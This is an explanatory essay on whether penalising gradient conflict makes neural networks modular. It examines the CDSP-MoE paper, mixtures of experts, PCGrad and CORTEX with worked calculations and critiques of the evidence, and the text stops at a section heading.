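# Can gradient conflict create modules in neural networks, and how would we know?

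## Shared parameters, modules and the claim to be tested

A neural network is modular when it divides into parts that do different work. Most trained networks do not divide this way. The same weights, the numbers adjusted during training, take part in almost everything the network does, which is one reason it is hard to explain how a network arrives at an output. Since the late 1980s researchers have tried to obtain modular networks, some by building the division in by hand and others by training the network so that it develops. A recent attempt at the second approach uses gradient conflict, which arises when training on different inputs would change the same weights in opposite directions. *Mixture-of-Experts with Gradient Conflict-Driven Subspace Topology Pruning for Emergent Modularity* (Gan and Lei, 2025) describes a network, CDSP-MoE, in which a penalty on such conflict is meant to sort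 a shared pool of weights into specialised and interpretable parts. Gan and Lei report that it does so on a mixture of three small image datasets, without labels identifying the task each input comes from.

### How training changes a shared weight

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct ones. For each weight one can calculate how the loss would change if that weight rose a little. The list of these values, one per weight, is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against it:

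new weight = old weight − η × gradient

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats this over many examples until the loss stops falling.

Training does not keep different kinds of input apart. Suppose half of the examples are of kind A and half are of kind B, and both kinds use a certain weight. The gradient on this weight is −2 for A and +1.5 for B, so raising the weight lowers A's loss and raises B's. Training on the mixture averages the gradients to −0.25. With η = 0.1, the weight rises by 0.025, whereas training on A alone would have raised it by 0.2. On this weight, A improves at an eighth of the speed and B gets slightly worse. In a real network the two gradients are long vectors, and they conflict when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, which means that a small gradient step for one kind of input hurts the other. When the cosine is positive,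 sharing helps, because the examples of B also train the network for A.

### The crosstalk argument

Plaut and Hinton raised the worry about shared weights in 1987, in the early years of backpropagation. In the simple networks of that period, input units fed a layer of hidden units, which fed the output units. Following them, Bullinaria (2001) argues in *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems* that a hidden unit that works for two or more outputs is likely to receive contradictory contributions to the weights feeding into it, and that the network then performs worse than one with separate hidden units for each output.

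In 1989 Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn devised a toy vision problem that became the standard illustration. The network sees one of nine patterns in one of nine positions on a five-by-five grid. Nine output units identify the pattern ("what") and nine others identify the position ("where"). A hidden unit connected to both groups receives the sum of their error signals, and on a given image the signal from the pattern units may push its activity up while the signal from the position units pushes it down. Jacobs, Jordan and Barto (1991) worked on this problem and argued that such crosstalk disappears if separate networks handle the two tasks, since no hidden unit then receives both signals. According to Bullinaria, their design also seemed to learn faster, forget less and generalise better.

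The effect of crosstalk depends on how hard the tasks are. *Modularity in a Connectionist Model of Morphology Acquisition* describes a network that had to identify both the root of a word and its inflection with one layer of 30 hidden units. When two tasks conflict in such a layer, either the network does both badly, or the simpler task takes over the layer and the network does the other badly. Splitting the layer by hand into two groups of 15 reduced the interference.

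The crosstalk argument does not prove that modules are always best. Bullinaria points out that a separate set of hidden units for every output would waste units, and that an efficient learning algorithm should be able to cope with contradictory signals anyway. He also notes that ordinary gradient descent alone does not form modules in response to crosstalk, but tends to spread the hidden layer's work over all its units. So the argument gives a reason to want modules but does not explain how a network would develop them.

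### Mixtures of experts

One answer was to let the network learn the division of labour along with the tasks. The motive, as Hinton explains in his lecture notes *Mixtures of Experts*, is that several models of middling complexity may do better than a single global one when a dataset contains several regimes in which input and output relate differently. The hard part is deciding which examples go to which model. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs et al., 1991) proposed a training procedure that also learns this assignment. Several networks, called experts, receive the input, and a separate gating network gives each expert i a weight pᵢ. The weights are positive and sum to one, and the system's output is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs.

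Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, train such a system by gradient descent on the error

E = −log Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−‖d − oᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

where d is the desired output, oᵢ the output of expert i, and σ a constant. The exponential is large when an expert comes close to the desired output. Suppose there are two experts, the gating network starts with a weight of 0.5 on each, and on some example the exponentials are 0.8 and 0.2. The first expert then gets 80% of the credit for that example. Its gating weight moves from 0.5 towards 0.8, and it also receives the larger share of the correction, so that it will do better still on similar examples. Over many rounds this feeds on itself. By the end of training, Nowlan and Hinton report, the gating network nearly always put a weight close to 1 on a single expert.

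The same procedure solved the "what" and "where" problem. In *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, Jacobs and Jordan gave the system three experts, with 36, 18 and no hidden units. In every simulation, the expert without hidden units learned the "where" task, which is simple enough to need none, and one of the larger experts learned the "what" task. However, the gating network's only input was a signal identifying the current task, so it did not have to learn that there were two.

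In today's large models, a mixture of experts is a layer inside a bigger network, and the gating network is usually called the router. Gan and Lei trace this form to Shazeer and colleagues (2017). For each token (a word or piece of a word), the router scores every expert and selects only the k experts with the highest scores, a rule known as top-k selection. The other experts do no computation for that token, so a model can hold far more parameters than it uses at any one time. The model Gan and Lei use for comparison selects two of eight experts.

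Because this training is self-reinforcing, an expert that does well early gets more inputs, improves on them and gets still more, while others hardly train. In 1991 Nowlan and Hinton found that many of their experts finished with negligible weights. That did no harm in a small system, but in a large one it wastes most of the parameters. Developers therefore add a load-balancing loss, an extra term that rises when the router spreads inputs unevenly over the experts. It rewards an even spread whether or not the inputs sent to the same expert have anything in common. Gan and Lei argue that forced balancing sends unrelated tokens through the same expert, where their gradients interfere, and that strictly separating the experts' weights fragments what the model learns. They therefore propose letting experts draw on common weights and using the gradient conflict to decide which expert keeps which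 weights.

### Why researchers want separable parts

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained network produces its outputs. If every weight contributes to every task, they have to search the whole network for the mechanism behind a single ability. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda from the team that developed gradient routing, aims to narrow that search. Gradient routing is a training method in which the developer chooses which parameters each kind of data can update. If training confines what a network learns about a subject to one region, researchers need to search only that region. A developer could also remove the related ability by disabling the region, which is called ablation. The agenda's most ambitious example is a hypothetical physics research assistant with no knowledge of human society, cybersecurity or its own implementation.

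Neuropsychologists have long reasoned about brains in a similar way. If one injury impairs reading but spares arithmetic, and another does the reverse, they infer that the two abilities depend on separate modules. This inference needs care in artificial networks. Bullinaria recounts that some early models seemed to show this double pattern without modules, and that later studies traced it to the models' small size.

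Some abilities may not be separable into different parts of a network. *Selective modularity* gives the example of a network that compresses and reconstructs images of handwritten digits. When trained only on the digits 0 to 4, it learns a code that also works for reconstructing 5 to 9 accurately. The network then has no separate region for 5 to 9 that anyone could study or remove.

### The claim in five premises

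Gan and Lei present it as a single finding that modularity emerges when training penalises conflict, but this finding rests on five premises, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. Gradients conflict more between subtasks than within one. Gan and Lei read conflict as a sign of "task-level incompatibility and latent structure". If two batches of images of clothing conflicted as much as a batch of clothing and a batch of digits, the amount of conflict would carry no information about where the subtasks divide.

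2. Penalising conflicting pathways separates them. Two experts that pull the same weights in opposite directions should end up using different weights. There are other ways for the conflict to go away: one of the two experts might simply fall out of use.

3. This needs no task labels. The usual way to get separate modules is to assign them. In *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026), for instance, the modular network has two recurrent modules, and the identity of the task determines which of them receives a stimulus. A penalty on conflict should find the division without that help.

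4. What results is modular, specialised and interpretable. A modular structure has dense connections within groups of units and sparse ones between them. Specialisation means that a group matters for one kind of input much more than for others, and a group is interpretable if a person can say what it does. A network may have any of these properties without the other two.

5. The conflict signal, and not something else in the training, caused it. Gan and Lei are explicit about this and call the conflict mechanism "the essential force that breaks symmetry".

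The fourth premise describes a finished network, while the fifth is about what the same training would have produced without the conflict signal. Even a perfect description of the finished network can't establish the fifth premise, because many other things in a training run could divide the work. The router sends experts more of the inputs they already handle well. The kinds of input may differ so much that almost any router would separate them, and the initial weights may favour a division before training starts.

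The older literature has clear cases of division without any conflict penalty. Nowlan and Hinton trained their mixture of experts to recognise ten vowels from 75 speakers. The experts received two resonance frequencies of each vowel, and the gating network received only the speaker's identity, with no indication of sex or age. In a typical run, one expert still handled 84% of the men and another 87% of the children, while the women were spread over several experts. When the gating network received the frequencies instead, the experts divided the vowels roughly by tongue position. These specialised parts are easy to describe, and they came from competition between the experts, since the error function has no term that compares one expert's gradient with another's. Which division appeared depended on the gating network's input.

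Separation can also result from how a network is wired to its inputs and outputs. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) describes a network trained to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, through separate input and output units. The network used few of the same weights for both sums, even though both were the same operation on the same distribution of numbers. How much a network shared weights depended more on where inputs entered and outputs left than on how similar the operations were.

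Even the choice of loss can determine whether modules evolve. Bullinaria simulated the evolution of a population of 200 networks, which learned the "what" and "where" tasks by gradient descent and passed on their architectures to their offspring. With a squared-error loss and 18 hidden units, the networks evolved until almost no hidden unit served both tasks. With cross-entropy, another standard loss, on the same tasks, they evolved until every hidden unit served both. When he doubled the number of hidden units, cross-entropy again produced no modules, but squared error produced them in some runs and not in others, and a different random seed could be enough to change the outcome.

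## What gradient conflict measures, and how much of it is noise

The first premise is that gradients conflict more between subtasks than within one. To test this with measurements, we need to know what a negative cosine between two tasks' gradients implies for their losses, and how often unrelated gradients have a negative cosine.

### From one task's gradient to another task's loss

Suppose that tasks a and b share a set of weights, and that their gradients on these weights are g_a and g_b. A training step on task a alone changes the weights by −η g_a, where η is again the learning rate. If the step is small, the loss of task b changes by

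ΔL_b ≈ −η (g_a · g_b)

Here g_a · g_b is the inner product of the two gradients, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. The step for a also lowers the loss of b if this product is positive, and raises it if the product is negative. In *Stiffness*, Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) derive this relation for pairs of single examples. The relation is a first-order approximation whose error grows with the square of the step size.

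The cosine divides the inner product by the lengths of both gradients:

cos φ = (g_a · g_b) / (‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖)

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines conflict as a negative cosine between two gradients, as do Gan and Lei. The sign of the cosine shows whether a small gradient descent step for one loss would raise or lower the other, but not by how much.

In joint training, however, the network follows the sum of the gradients, so both tasks can improve even when the cosine is negative. Take g_a = (2, 1) and g_b = (−1, 1). Their inner product is −2 + 1 = −1 and their lengths are √5 and √2, so the cosine is −1/√10, or about −0.32. The sum is (1, 2). A step against it changes the loss of a by −η(2·1 + 1·2) = −4η and the loss of b by −η(−1·1 + 1·2) = −η, so both losses fall. Each falls by less than it would if the network followed that task's gradient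 alone at the same rate, which would lower the loss of a by 5η or the loss of b by 2η.

To first order, the joint step harms task b only if the cosine is negative and g_b is shorter than g_a multiplied by the cosine's absolute value. At a cosine of −0.32, g_a would have to be more than three times as long as g_b, and in the example it is only 1.6 times as long. The earlier example with a single weight, where B got worse, was an extreme case because the cosine on one weight can only be 1 or −1. When the gradients conflict there, any difference in size harms the task with the smaller gradient.

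*PiKE* (2025), a paper on mixing training data for large models, therefore defines a task as conflicting if its gradient has a negative inner product with the overall gradient. By this definition the example contains no conflict, because both tasks' gradients have a positive inner product with the overall gradient, (1, 2). Two reports of how common conflict is are hard to compare if one checks pairs of tasks and the other checks each task against the overall gradient.

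*Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022) called the relation between conflict and negative transfer, where tasks do worse together than apart, "still poorly understood". Jung, Kang and Han (2026), in *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning*, study how to choose which images people should label next for a network with several vision tasks. They first trained a network on 1% of the data. For 1,000 images from the photo collection COCO, they then compared the cosine between the task gradients with the fall in loss after training. The images with the strongest conflict brought larger falls, and a selection rule that penalised conflict did worse than one that ignored it. Choosing data is a different problem from pruning connections, but here penalising conflict excluded examples that the network could have learned from.

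### Conflict between unrelated gradients

Suppose that two gradients with d entries each point in independent random directions, with every direction equally likely. This is a null model, a randomised counterpart that shows what a measure gives when the structure in question is absent. Reversing one gradient flips the sign of the cosine, and the reversed gradient is as likely as the original, so half of all pairs conflict.

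The cosine between two gradients with random directions in d dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. If we rotate the axes so that the first gradient points along one of them, the cosine is the matching entry of the second gradient, scaled to length one. By symmetry, that entry averages zero, and its square averages 1/d because the squares of all d entries sum to one. *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (Sankararaman, De et al., 2019) uses the same property of random vectors to explain why a linear model with many parameters and few examples should have nearly orthogonal gradients, which neither help nor hurt each other.

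The conflict score is the size of the cosine when the cosine is negative, and zero otherwise. Over many random pairs, the cosines average out to about zero, but the mean score is positive because no score is negative. For large d, the cosine is roughly normally distributed, so the mean score is about 1/√(2πd).

| Entries in the gradient (d) | Standard deviation of the cosine | Mean conflict score |
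|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 256 | 0.063 | 0.025 |
| 8,192 | 0.011 | 0.0044 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |

At d = 256, the average cosine of a thousand random pairs would typically lie within about 0.002 of zero, but their average conflict score would still be 0.025. Taking more measurements would make the estimate of that score more precise, not bring it closer to zero.

Larger batches may not reduce the noise in the cosine either. Sankararaman and colleagues note that the inner product of two batch gradients varies less as the batches grow. But if the gradients are only sampling noise, their lengths shrink too, and because the cosine divides by those lengths, it stays as noisy as before. A larger batch makes the cosine less noisy only if the true average gradient is nonzero.

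The values in the table are also the lowest to expect from unrelated gradients, because real gradients do not vary equally in all directions. If nearly all of their variation lies in 16 directions, unrelated gradients behave roughly as if d were 16, with a mean score near 0.10, even in a network with millions of weights. Researchers therefore have to measure the noise level in each network they study.

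Gan and Lei present very similar mathematics as evidence for their mechanism. Their Lemma 1, "Inevitability of Gradient Interference", concerns the gradients of two distinct tasks on the weights they share. Because the tasks are distinct, Gan and Lei assume that these gradients are independent random vectors with no preferred direction. They then derive that the cosine between them is negative with probability 0.5 and approaches a normal distribution with variance 1/d. They conclude that sharing weights makes conflict inevitable.

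This is the null model. The proof assumes nothing about the tasks except that their gradients are independent, so it also holds for two streams of random numbers. It shows that experts with shared weights will often have negative cosines, but it gives every pair of tasks the same distribution. In the experiment with handwritten digits, cursive Japanese characters and pictures of clothing, the digits would then conflict with the Japanese characters as much as with the clothing. The first premise can therefore be true only if the lemma's assumption is false.

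The same problem affects Theorem 1, in which Gan and Lei argue that training will almost surely prune a connection under "persistent conflict". They define this as an expected conflict score above some positive number. Random gradients meet this condition, with an expected score of 0.025 at d = 256. This figure is inferred from the normal distribution in their lemma, as they do not calculate it. The theorem also assumes that the conflict term outweighs both the connection's benefit to the task and the regularisation. Whether noise alone could outweigh them depends on the training settings.

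None of this shows that the conflict in CDSP-MoE was noise. It may well have been stronger between the datasets than within them. Gan and Lei plot the penalty terms during training but report no cosines between or within datasets.

### Conflict within one task

Gradients from different batches of a single task conflict too. Sankararaman and colleagues trained convolutional networks to sort the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. After each pass through the data, they drew 100 pairs of 128-image batches and computed the cosine between the two gradients in each pair. At the end of training, the cosines clustered around zero. Widening the layers tightened the cluster, and increasing the depth from 16 to 40 layers loosened it.

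The null model predicts the effect of width, because a wider network has more weights and its cosines should be closer to zero. It does not predict the effect of depth, since a deeper network also has more weights and its cosines should have moved closer to zero too. Depth must therefore have changed how the gradients relate to one another, or confined them to fewer directions. With both skip connections and batch normalisation, two standard devices for training deep networks, conflict stayed relatively low even in very deep ones. All these results came from one dataset and one task, so a difference in conflict between two architectures is weak evidence about the tasks.

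The best support for the first premise comes from Fort and colleagues. They trained networks on several image datasets, including two that Gan and Lei also use, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). At various points in training, they froze the weights and compared the gradients of single images, usually from a fixed set of about 500. At the start, a gradient step on one image lowered the loss on other images of the same class and had no consistent effect on other classes. As training went on, the gradients of different classes also became more aligned, provided the network was powerful enough to learn the dataset.

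They found finer structure in CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes fall into groups of five related ones. Although the network trained only on the hundred classes, gradients were better aligned between images from different classes of the same group than between images from classes in general. There was also a weaker division between living and non-living things. Gradient alignment can therefore carry information about categories that nobody gave to the network, which is the kind of signal a conflict penalty would need.

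It has two limitations as support for CDSP-MoE. The first is that the signal fades once a network starts to overfit, meaning that it learns details of the training images that do not generalise. Alignment then falls towards zero within classes as well as between them, which would leave little signal for a penalty that acts late in training.

The second is that the signal follows classes, and each of the three datasets in CDSP-MoE has ten. The conflict score doesn't favour dividing the images by dataset over dividing them by class or by stroke thickness. Some conflict between classes may also come from the output layer alone. Each example trains the network to raise the score for its own class and lower the scores for the others, even if the classes could share everything below that layer. This might have contributed to a result from Fort and colleagues, who fine-tuned the language model BERT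 on sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset and found that alignment between classes started out negative and rose towards zero.

### Between tasks and within them

Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, made the most direct comparison of gradient conflict between tasks and within a task. They used networks with a shared body and a separate output part for each task, and measured gradients on the shared weights throughout training. They measured conflict between tasks by comparing two tasks' gradients on the same image, and conflict within a task by comparing its gradients on two images from the same batch.

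The results differed between datasets. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the two tasks were to label regions of an image and to estimate depth. The spread of gradient cosines between these tasks lay entirely inside the spread between images within one task. On CelebA, where the tasks are to recognise 40 attributes of faces, such as a moustache or wavy hair, the reverse was mostly true. Elich and colleagues conclude that conflict in gradient direction is not specific to multi-task learning, and can even be stronger between samples than between tasks.

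Gradient length separated the tasks better. In every setting, gradients from two tasks differed more in length, on average, than gradients from two images of the same task. CDSP-MoE's conflict score is built on the cosine, which discards length, so if tasks differ mainly in the size of their gradients, the score leaves out the clearest difference between them.

The comparison is coarse, as Elich and colleagues point out. Gradients of single images are very noisy, and averaging over a batch would remove much of the variation within a task and might reveal a difference between tasks. Their tasks also share the same images, whereas in CDSP-MoE each task has its own. Images of clothing and images of digits activate a network differently from the first layer on, which could produce more conflict, or less if they use few of the same weights. A suitable test would use the same weights to compare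 gradient cosines between batches from different datasets with those between batches from the same dataset. The evidence so far makes the first premise plausible for classes but doesn't settle it for tasks.

### Large models and small encoders

*PiKE* reports that gradient conflicts are common in vision and in small language models but rare in the training of large language models, where task gradients tend to be aligned or nearly orthogonal. It compares each task's gradient with the overall gradient, which finds less conflict than comparing tasks in pairs. But *TRINITY* (2026), a benchmark for finding highlights in videos, describes a similar pattern for pairs. The cosines between the gradients of its model's three task losses were negative early in training and then settled near zero. Aligned-MTL, a method designed to reduce conflict, dampened the early fluctuations but did not change where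 the cosines settled.

The cosine between two tasks' gradients can be near zero because of noise, or because conflict in one part of the network offsets agreement in another. The noise arises because each batch gradient is the task's average gradient plus a sampling error. If the error is as long as the average gradient, the measured cosine is about half its true value, and if it is three times as long, about a tenth.

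Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, give an example that may involve the second. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, to improve a four-billion-parameter language model in code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing. When they trained on the domains in that order, the mathematics score rose to 66.49 after the mathematics stage and fell to 57.66 by the end. Yet when they trained on all four together, the cosine between the full gradients of mathematics and question answering stayed close to zero throughout. Within individual modules, the gradients consistently conflicted in some places and consistently aligned in others.

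Ding and colleagues treat this breakdown only as a hint, since it covers whole modules and describes the gradients at single moments. But it would be hard to explain by chance alone, because a module in such a model has very many weights and the sign persisted over training.

They found a similar pattern in the weights after training. For each domain, they identified the 10% of neurons per layer that training had changed most, and these sets overlapped only weakly between domains. On the neurons that mathematics and question answering had both changed, the changes pointed in opposite directions in layers 3 to 6 and in similar directions in layers 14 to 21. The conflict found therefore depends on where in the network it is measured. This favours the approach of Gan and Lei, who compute the cosine only on the weights that two experts share, although comparing fewer weights gives a noisier result.

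The same study also gives a reason why the amount of gradient conflict can differ from the amount of damage. How much the loss on mathematics changes depends on its gradient and also on its curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. When a model has just finished training on mathematics, its gradient on mathematics is near zero, so the cosine with another task's gradient can take almost any value, but a later move in a sensitive direction still raises the loss. Ding and colleagues measured four to seven times as much curvature along the direction they had singled out as along comparable random ones. They undid 9.8% of the later weight changes and recovered 57.4% of the mathematics accuracy that the model had lost through training on question answering.

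Gradient conflict can be far from zero in a small network. Takahashi (2026), in *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation*, trained an encoder to compress noisy observations of two signals into two numbers, from which the network had to reconstruct both signals. Takahashi used two procedures to make the network favour one signal. The first gave the network clearer observations of that signal and weighted both reconstruction errors equally. The second gave it observations of both signals that were equally clear on average, but weighted the favoured signal's error at 0.8 and the other's at 0.2. Takahashi tuned the two procedures to produce nearly the same preference.

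The measure of conflict here is how much two gradients cancel. The square of their sum is the sum of their squares plus twice their product. When the gradients conflict, the product is negative and cancels part of the squares. Summed over training, the product term cancelled 94% and 93% of the squares in the encoder's two layers under the first procedure, and 28% and 25% under the second.

So the same two tasks, in the same architecture and with a similar outcome, produced more than three times as much conflict in one case as in the other. Some of the gap follows arithmetically from the task weights. Two equally long and exactly opposite gradients cancel the whole sum of their squared lengths when weighted equally, but only 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8² + 0.2²), or 47%, when weighted 0.8 and 0.2. The amount of conflict therefore depends on how training presents and weights the tasks, as well as on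 the tasks themselves.

These numbers come from a tiny network whose two-number code forces the signals to compete. Takahashi states that generative AI proposed and carried out most of the experiments. The numbers are good evidence that conflict can vary this much, but we can't use them to predict how much conflict a larger model will have.

### Changing the update and leaving the network alone

Before anyone used conflict to shape a network, the usual remedy was to correct the training step. The best-known method is PCGrad, short for projecting conflicting gradients, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020. It compares the tasks in pairs. If the cosine is zero or positive, it does nothing. If the cosine is negative, it replaces g_a with

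g_a − [(g_a · g_b) / ‖g_b‖²] g_b

which removes the part of g_a that points against g_b, and it treats g_b in the same way. In the example above, g_a turns from (2, 1) into (1.5, 1.5) and g_b from (−1, 1) into (−0.6, 1.2). A step against their sum, (0.9, 2.7), lowers the loss of a by 4.5η and that of b by 1.8η, compared with 4η and η before. The step is also 27% longer, which accounts for part of the gain. For a step of the original length, b would gain about 40% and a would lose about 12%.

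Yu and colleagues write that conflicting gradients are "not detrimental on their own". They expect harm when the gradients conflict, one is much longer than the other, and the loss has high curvature, all at the same time. The longer gradient then dominates the step. Because of the curvature, the step helps the dominant task less and hurts the other task more than you would expect from the gradients alone.

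One of their theorems gives conditions under which a PCGrad step reaches a lower total loss than an ordinary one. Besides high curvature and a sufficiently large step, it requires that

cos φ ≤ −2‖g_a‖‖g_b‖ / (‖g_a‖² + ‖g_b‖²)

The fraction is 1 for gradients of equal length and approaches 0 as their lengths diverge. One gradient would have to be about six times as long as the other at the example's cosine of −0.32, and about 32 times as long at −0.06, a typical negative value for unrelated gradients with 256 entries. The theorem therefore gives little reason to correct weak conflicts that arise by chance.

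Yu and colleagues report large benefits, including an absolute improvement of more than 30% in multi-task reinforcement learning. Later studies, two of which Elich and colleagues summarise, questioned whether such methods are necessary. Xin and colleagues searched extensively over training settings and found that giving each task's loss a well-chosen weight worked as well as many specialised methods, or better. Kurin and colleagues found that fixed weights, combined with common regularisation and stabilisation techniques, matched the more sophisticated methods.

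Elich and colleagues add that the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, can decide such comparisons. CAGrad, a relative of PCGrad, was introduced with a two-dimensional demonstration of its advantage. Elich and colleagues repeated this demonstration with plain gradient descent and with Adam, a standard optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately. With Adam at the original learning rate of 0.001, only CAGrad reached the best solution from every starting point within 100,000 steps. At a rate of 0.1, adding the gradients without correction took at most 709 steps, CAGrad 802 and PCGrad 34,175.

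In their larger tests on street scenes and indoor images, no specialised method trained with the older optimiser, gradient descent with momentum, beat plain summing with Adam on every measure. They do not dismiss the specialised methods, though, because some gained significantly on one measure while losing only a little on another.

PCGrad is still used. Jung and colleagues don't use conflict to choose images, but they apply PCGrad when they train on the chosen ones. Takahashi used it as an experimental intervention and found that its effects can last beyond the step in which it is applied. Adam keeps running averages of squared gradients, and under the first procedure PCGrad increased the sum of these averages across the encoder by 42%. When Takahashi transferred only these averages into a network trained without PCGrad, that network adapted less over the next ten steps of a changed task.

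PCGrad recomputes the conflict at each step and never restricts which weights a task may use, so a chance conflict does little damage. At a cosine of −0.06, the part it removes is 6% as long as the gradient. If a penalty weakens connections in proportion to the conflict score, as in CDSP-MoE, chance conflicts can add up over thousands of steps, because the penalty itself never strengthens a connection again.

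## What it means to do without task labels

PCGrad needs a separate gradient for each task, so someone has to label every example with its task. According to the third premise, a conflict penalty can find the division without these labels. But task labels can enter a method at three points, and a method that avoids them at one may still depend on them at another.

A method may use task labels to compute conflict, by grouping examples by task before it computes gradients. It may also give the labels to the router, or to whatever else decides which parameters an example uses or updates. After training, researchers may use labels to judge the result, for instance by counting how many images from each dataset went to each expert.

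Researchers can use task labels to evaluate a network and still claim that it was trained without them. They can't say that an expert handles clothing unless they know which images show clothing. However, relying on these labels limits what they can find. If they only counted how many images from each dataset go to each expert, they would miss a division by stroke thickness. Supervised training still needs correct answers, such as "this is a 7", but these are not task labels.

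### Methods that are told the task

Gradient routing depends on labels most directly, because they determine which part of each gradient a mask blocks. The method doesn't measure conflict. But the labels don't have to cover all the data. When the method's developers confined the updates for the word "California" to one dimension of a language model, the model also came to associate words such as "Oregon" and "Texas" with that dimension.

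*Recon* (2023) uses gradients to choose which layers of a shared network to split. It ranks the layers by how strongly the tasks' gradients conflict there, and gives each task its own copy of the layers with the most conflict. Extra parameters alone might improve the results, so the experiments included networks that copied the first or the last few layers instead. Both did worse on a dataset combining MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On Cityscapes, the ranking picked out similar layers at different stages of training, which would be surprising if the conflict scores were mostly noise. But the gradients only determine where the network splits. The method still needs a separate gradient for each task, and each copied layer belongs to a named task.

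Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the experts in *PRISM* as self-organised, but the router also receives labels. They train one small vision model to imitate three large ones, called teachers. The router receives the teacher's identity during this stage and the task's identity in a later one. It needs the teacher's identity because all three teachers receive the same images, so an image alone does not indicate which teacher to imitate.

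Tang and colleagues measure gradient conflict only as a check on the trained network. The cosines between different teachers' gradients cluster near zero in the experts but spread widely in the shared layers, which they interpret as reduced interference. However, cosines between unrelated gradients also cluster near zero, and many experts received most of their updates from a single teacher. A plain mixture of experts without the teacher and task information did much worse, but it also lacked several other parts of the design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels.

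### Letting gradients assign the modules: CORTEX

*CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026) trains ordinary language models so that modules form among their existing weights. Meng and colleagues divide the weights into groups, each the size of one attention head (one of the parallel units through which a transformer relates words to each other) or of 128 channels in a feed-forward layer. Every group has seven assignment weights that sum to one. One is for a shared module, and the other six are for specialised modules, each with a fixed domain such as law or mathematics.

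At each update, Meng and colleagues sort the examples by their domain labels and compute one gradient per domain. Let g_k be the gradient of domain k on a particular group. The group's utility score for the shared module is

u_shared = average of cos(g_p, g_q) over all pairs of domains

and its score for the module of domain m is

u_m = ‖g_m‖ / Σₖ ‖g_k‖ − average of cos(g_m, g_q) over the other domains q

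A group suits the shared module if its gradients from the different domains point in similar directions, and a specialised module if one domain supplies much of the gradient and the other domains' gradients point in other directions. Unlike the conflict score in CDSP-MoE, these scores also depend on the length of the gradients. In experiments by Elich and colleagues, length separated tasks better than direction did.

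If all six gradients have the same length and every pair has the same cosine, the two kinds of score are equal at a cosine of 1/12, or about 0.08. Below that value, the group goes to a specialised module even if the gradients are merely unrelated, and a small difference in length can determine which module.

Training moves the assignment weights towards the module with the highest score, because the loss for this step is lowest when that module has all the weight, even if its score is only slightly higher than the others. Meng and colleagues report that a group's largest assignment weight averages between 0.84 and 0.90. Since a small difference in scores can produce a weight this large, the result does not show that the domains made very different demands on the group.

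The labels also control the updates. Each domain's gradient on a group is scaled in proportion to the sum of the group's weights for the shared module and for that domain's own module. A group that belongs entirely to the legal module therefore learns only from legal text. This works like gradient routing, except that the masks depend on the gradients instead of being chosen by a person. After training, the model runs as an ordinary network without labels.

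The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, learned six artificial tasks, such as reversing a sequence of digits or adding two numbers. It gave exactly the right answer 97.6% of the time on average, compared with 90.1% after ordinary training, and beat all six comparison methods on every task. Meng and colleagues also trained two Qwen3 language models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, on general text, code, mathematics, biomedicine, law and reasoning. At each size, CORTEX had the lowest loss in five of the six domains.

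The test for specialisation removes one module at a time. The selective lesion score is the resulting rise in loss on one domain minus the average rise on the other five. The control models were trained in the same way, but with assignment weights that were set at random and then kept fixed.

| Model | Assignment | Rise in loss on the module's own domain | Average rise on the other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
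| 160M | Random | 0.0097 | 0.0086 |
| 160M | Learned | 0.1901 | 0.0064 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 0.0374 | 0.0108 |
| Qwen3-8B | Learned | 0.1557 | 0.0106 |
| Qwen3-32B | Random | 0.0298 | 0.0097 |
| Qwen3-32B | Learned | 0.1657 | 0.0059 |

The learned modules are clearly more selective than the random ones, but part of the gap could come from how much of each group a removal deletes, rather than from how well the modules match the domains. Random weights spread each group over all seven modules, so removing one module shrinks every group by about 14% on average. Removing a learned module deletes some groups almost completely.

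In both Qwen3 models, removing a random module damaged performance on its own domain at least three times as much as on the others. These modules had not been matched to their domains, and only the label-controlled updates linked the two. Labels can therefore produce some specialisation even when gradients are not used to assign modules to domains.

Meng and colleagues also report mutual information, here a measure of how well a gradient's domain predicts the module it falls in. At 160M, the value is similar for random assignments (1.386) and learned ones (1.456). The random value is also hard to explain, because random weights drawn as they describe should give at most about 0.35 by their definition. That ceiling is an inference from the published settings, and the code may differ, but the ablations are safer evidence.

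In a stricter control, Meng and colleagues shuffle the learned assignments after training. They swap assignment weights between groups of the same shape within a weight matrix, then rescale the weights they remove to keep their overall size the same. Shuffling lowered the average selective lesion score from 0.1837 to 0.0548 in the small model and from 0.1452 to 0.0427 in Qwen3-8B, the two models for which they report this test. The damage therefore depends on which groups they remove, as well as on how much weight they remove.

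About 30% of the score remained after the shuffle. If the shuffle had removed all information about the domains, the average should have been near zero, because each module's scores sum to zero across the six domains. So some of the match must come from features that the shuffle preserves, such as which layers a module occupies or how large it is.

Neither control tests whether the gradient similarities were necessary. Testing that would require a model that assigns every group firmly to one randomly chosen module from the start, while the labels control the updates as usual. CORTEX can't support the third premise because it uses labels both to compute the scores and to direct the updates. Meng and colleagues list the need for meaningful domain labels as a limitation, because real domains overlap and labels can be noisy.

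### Comparing examples instead of tasks

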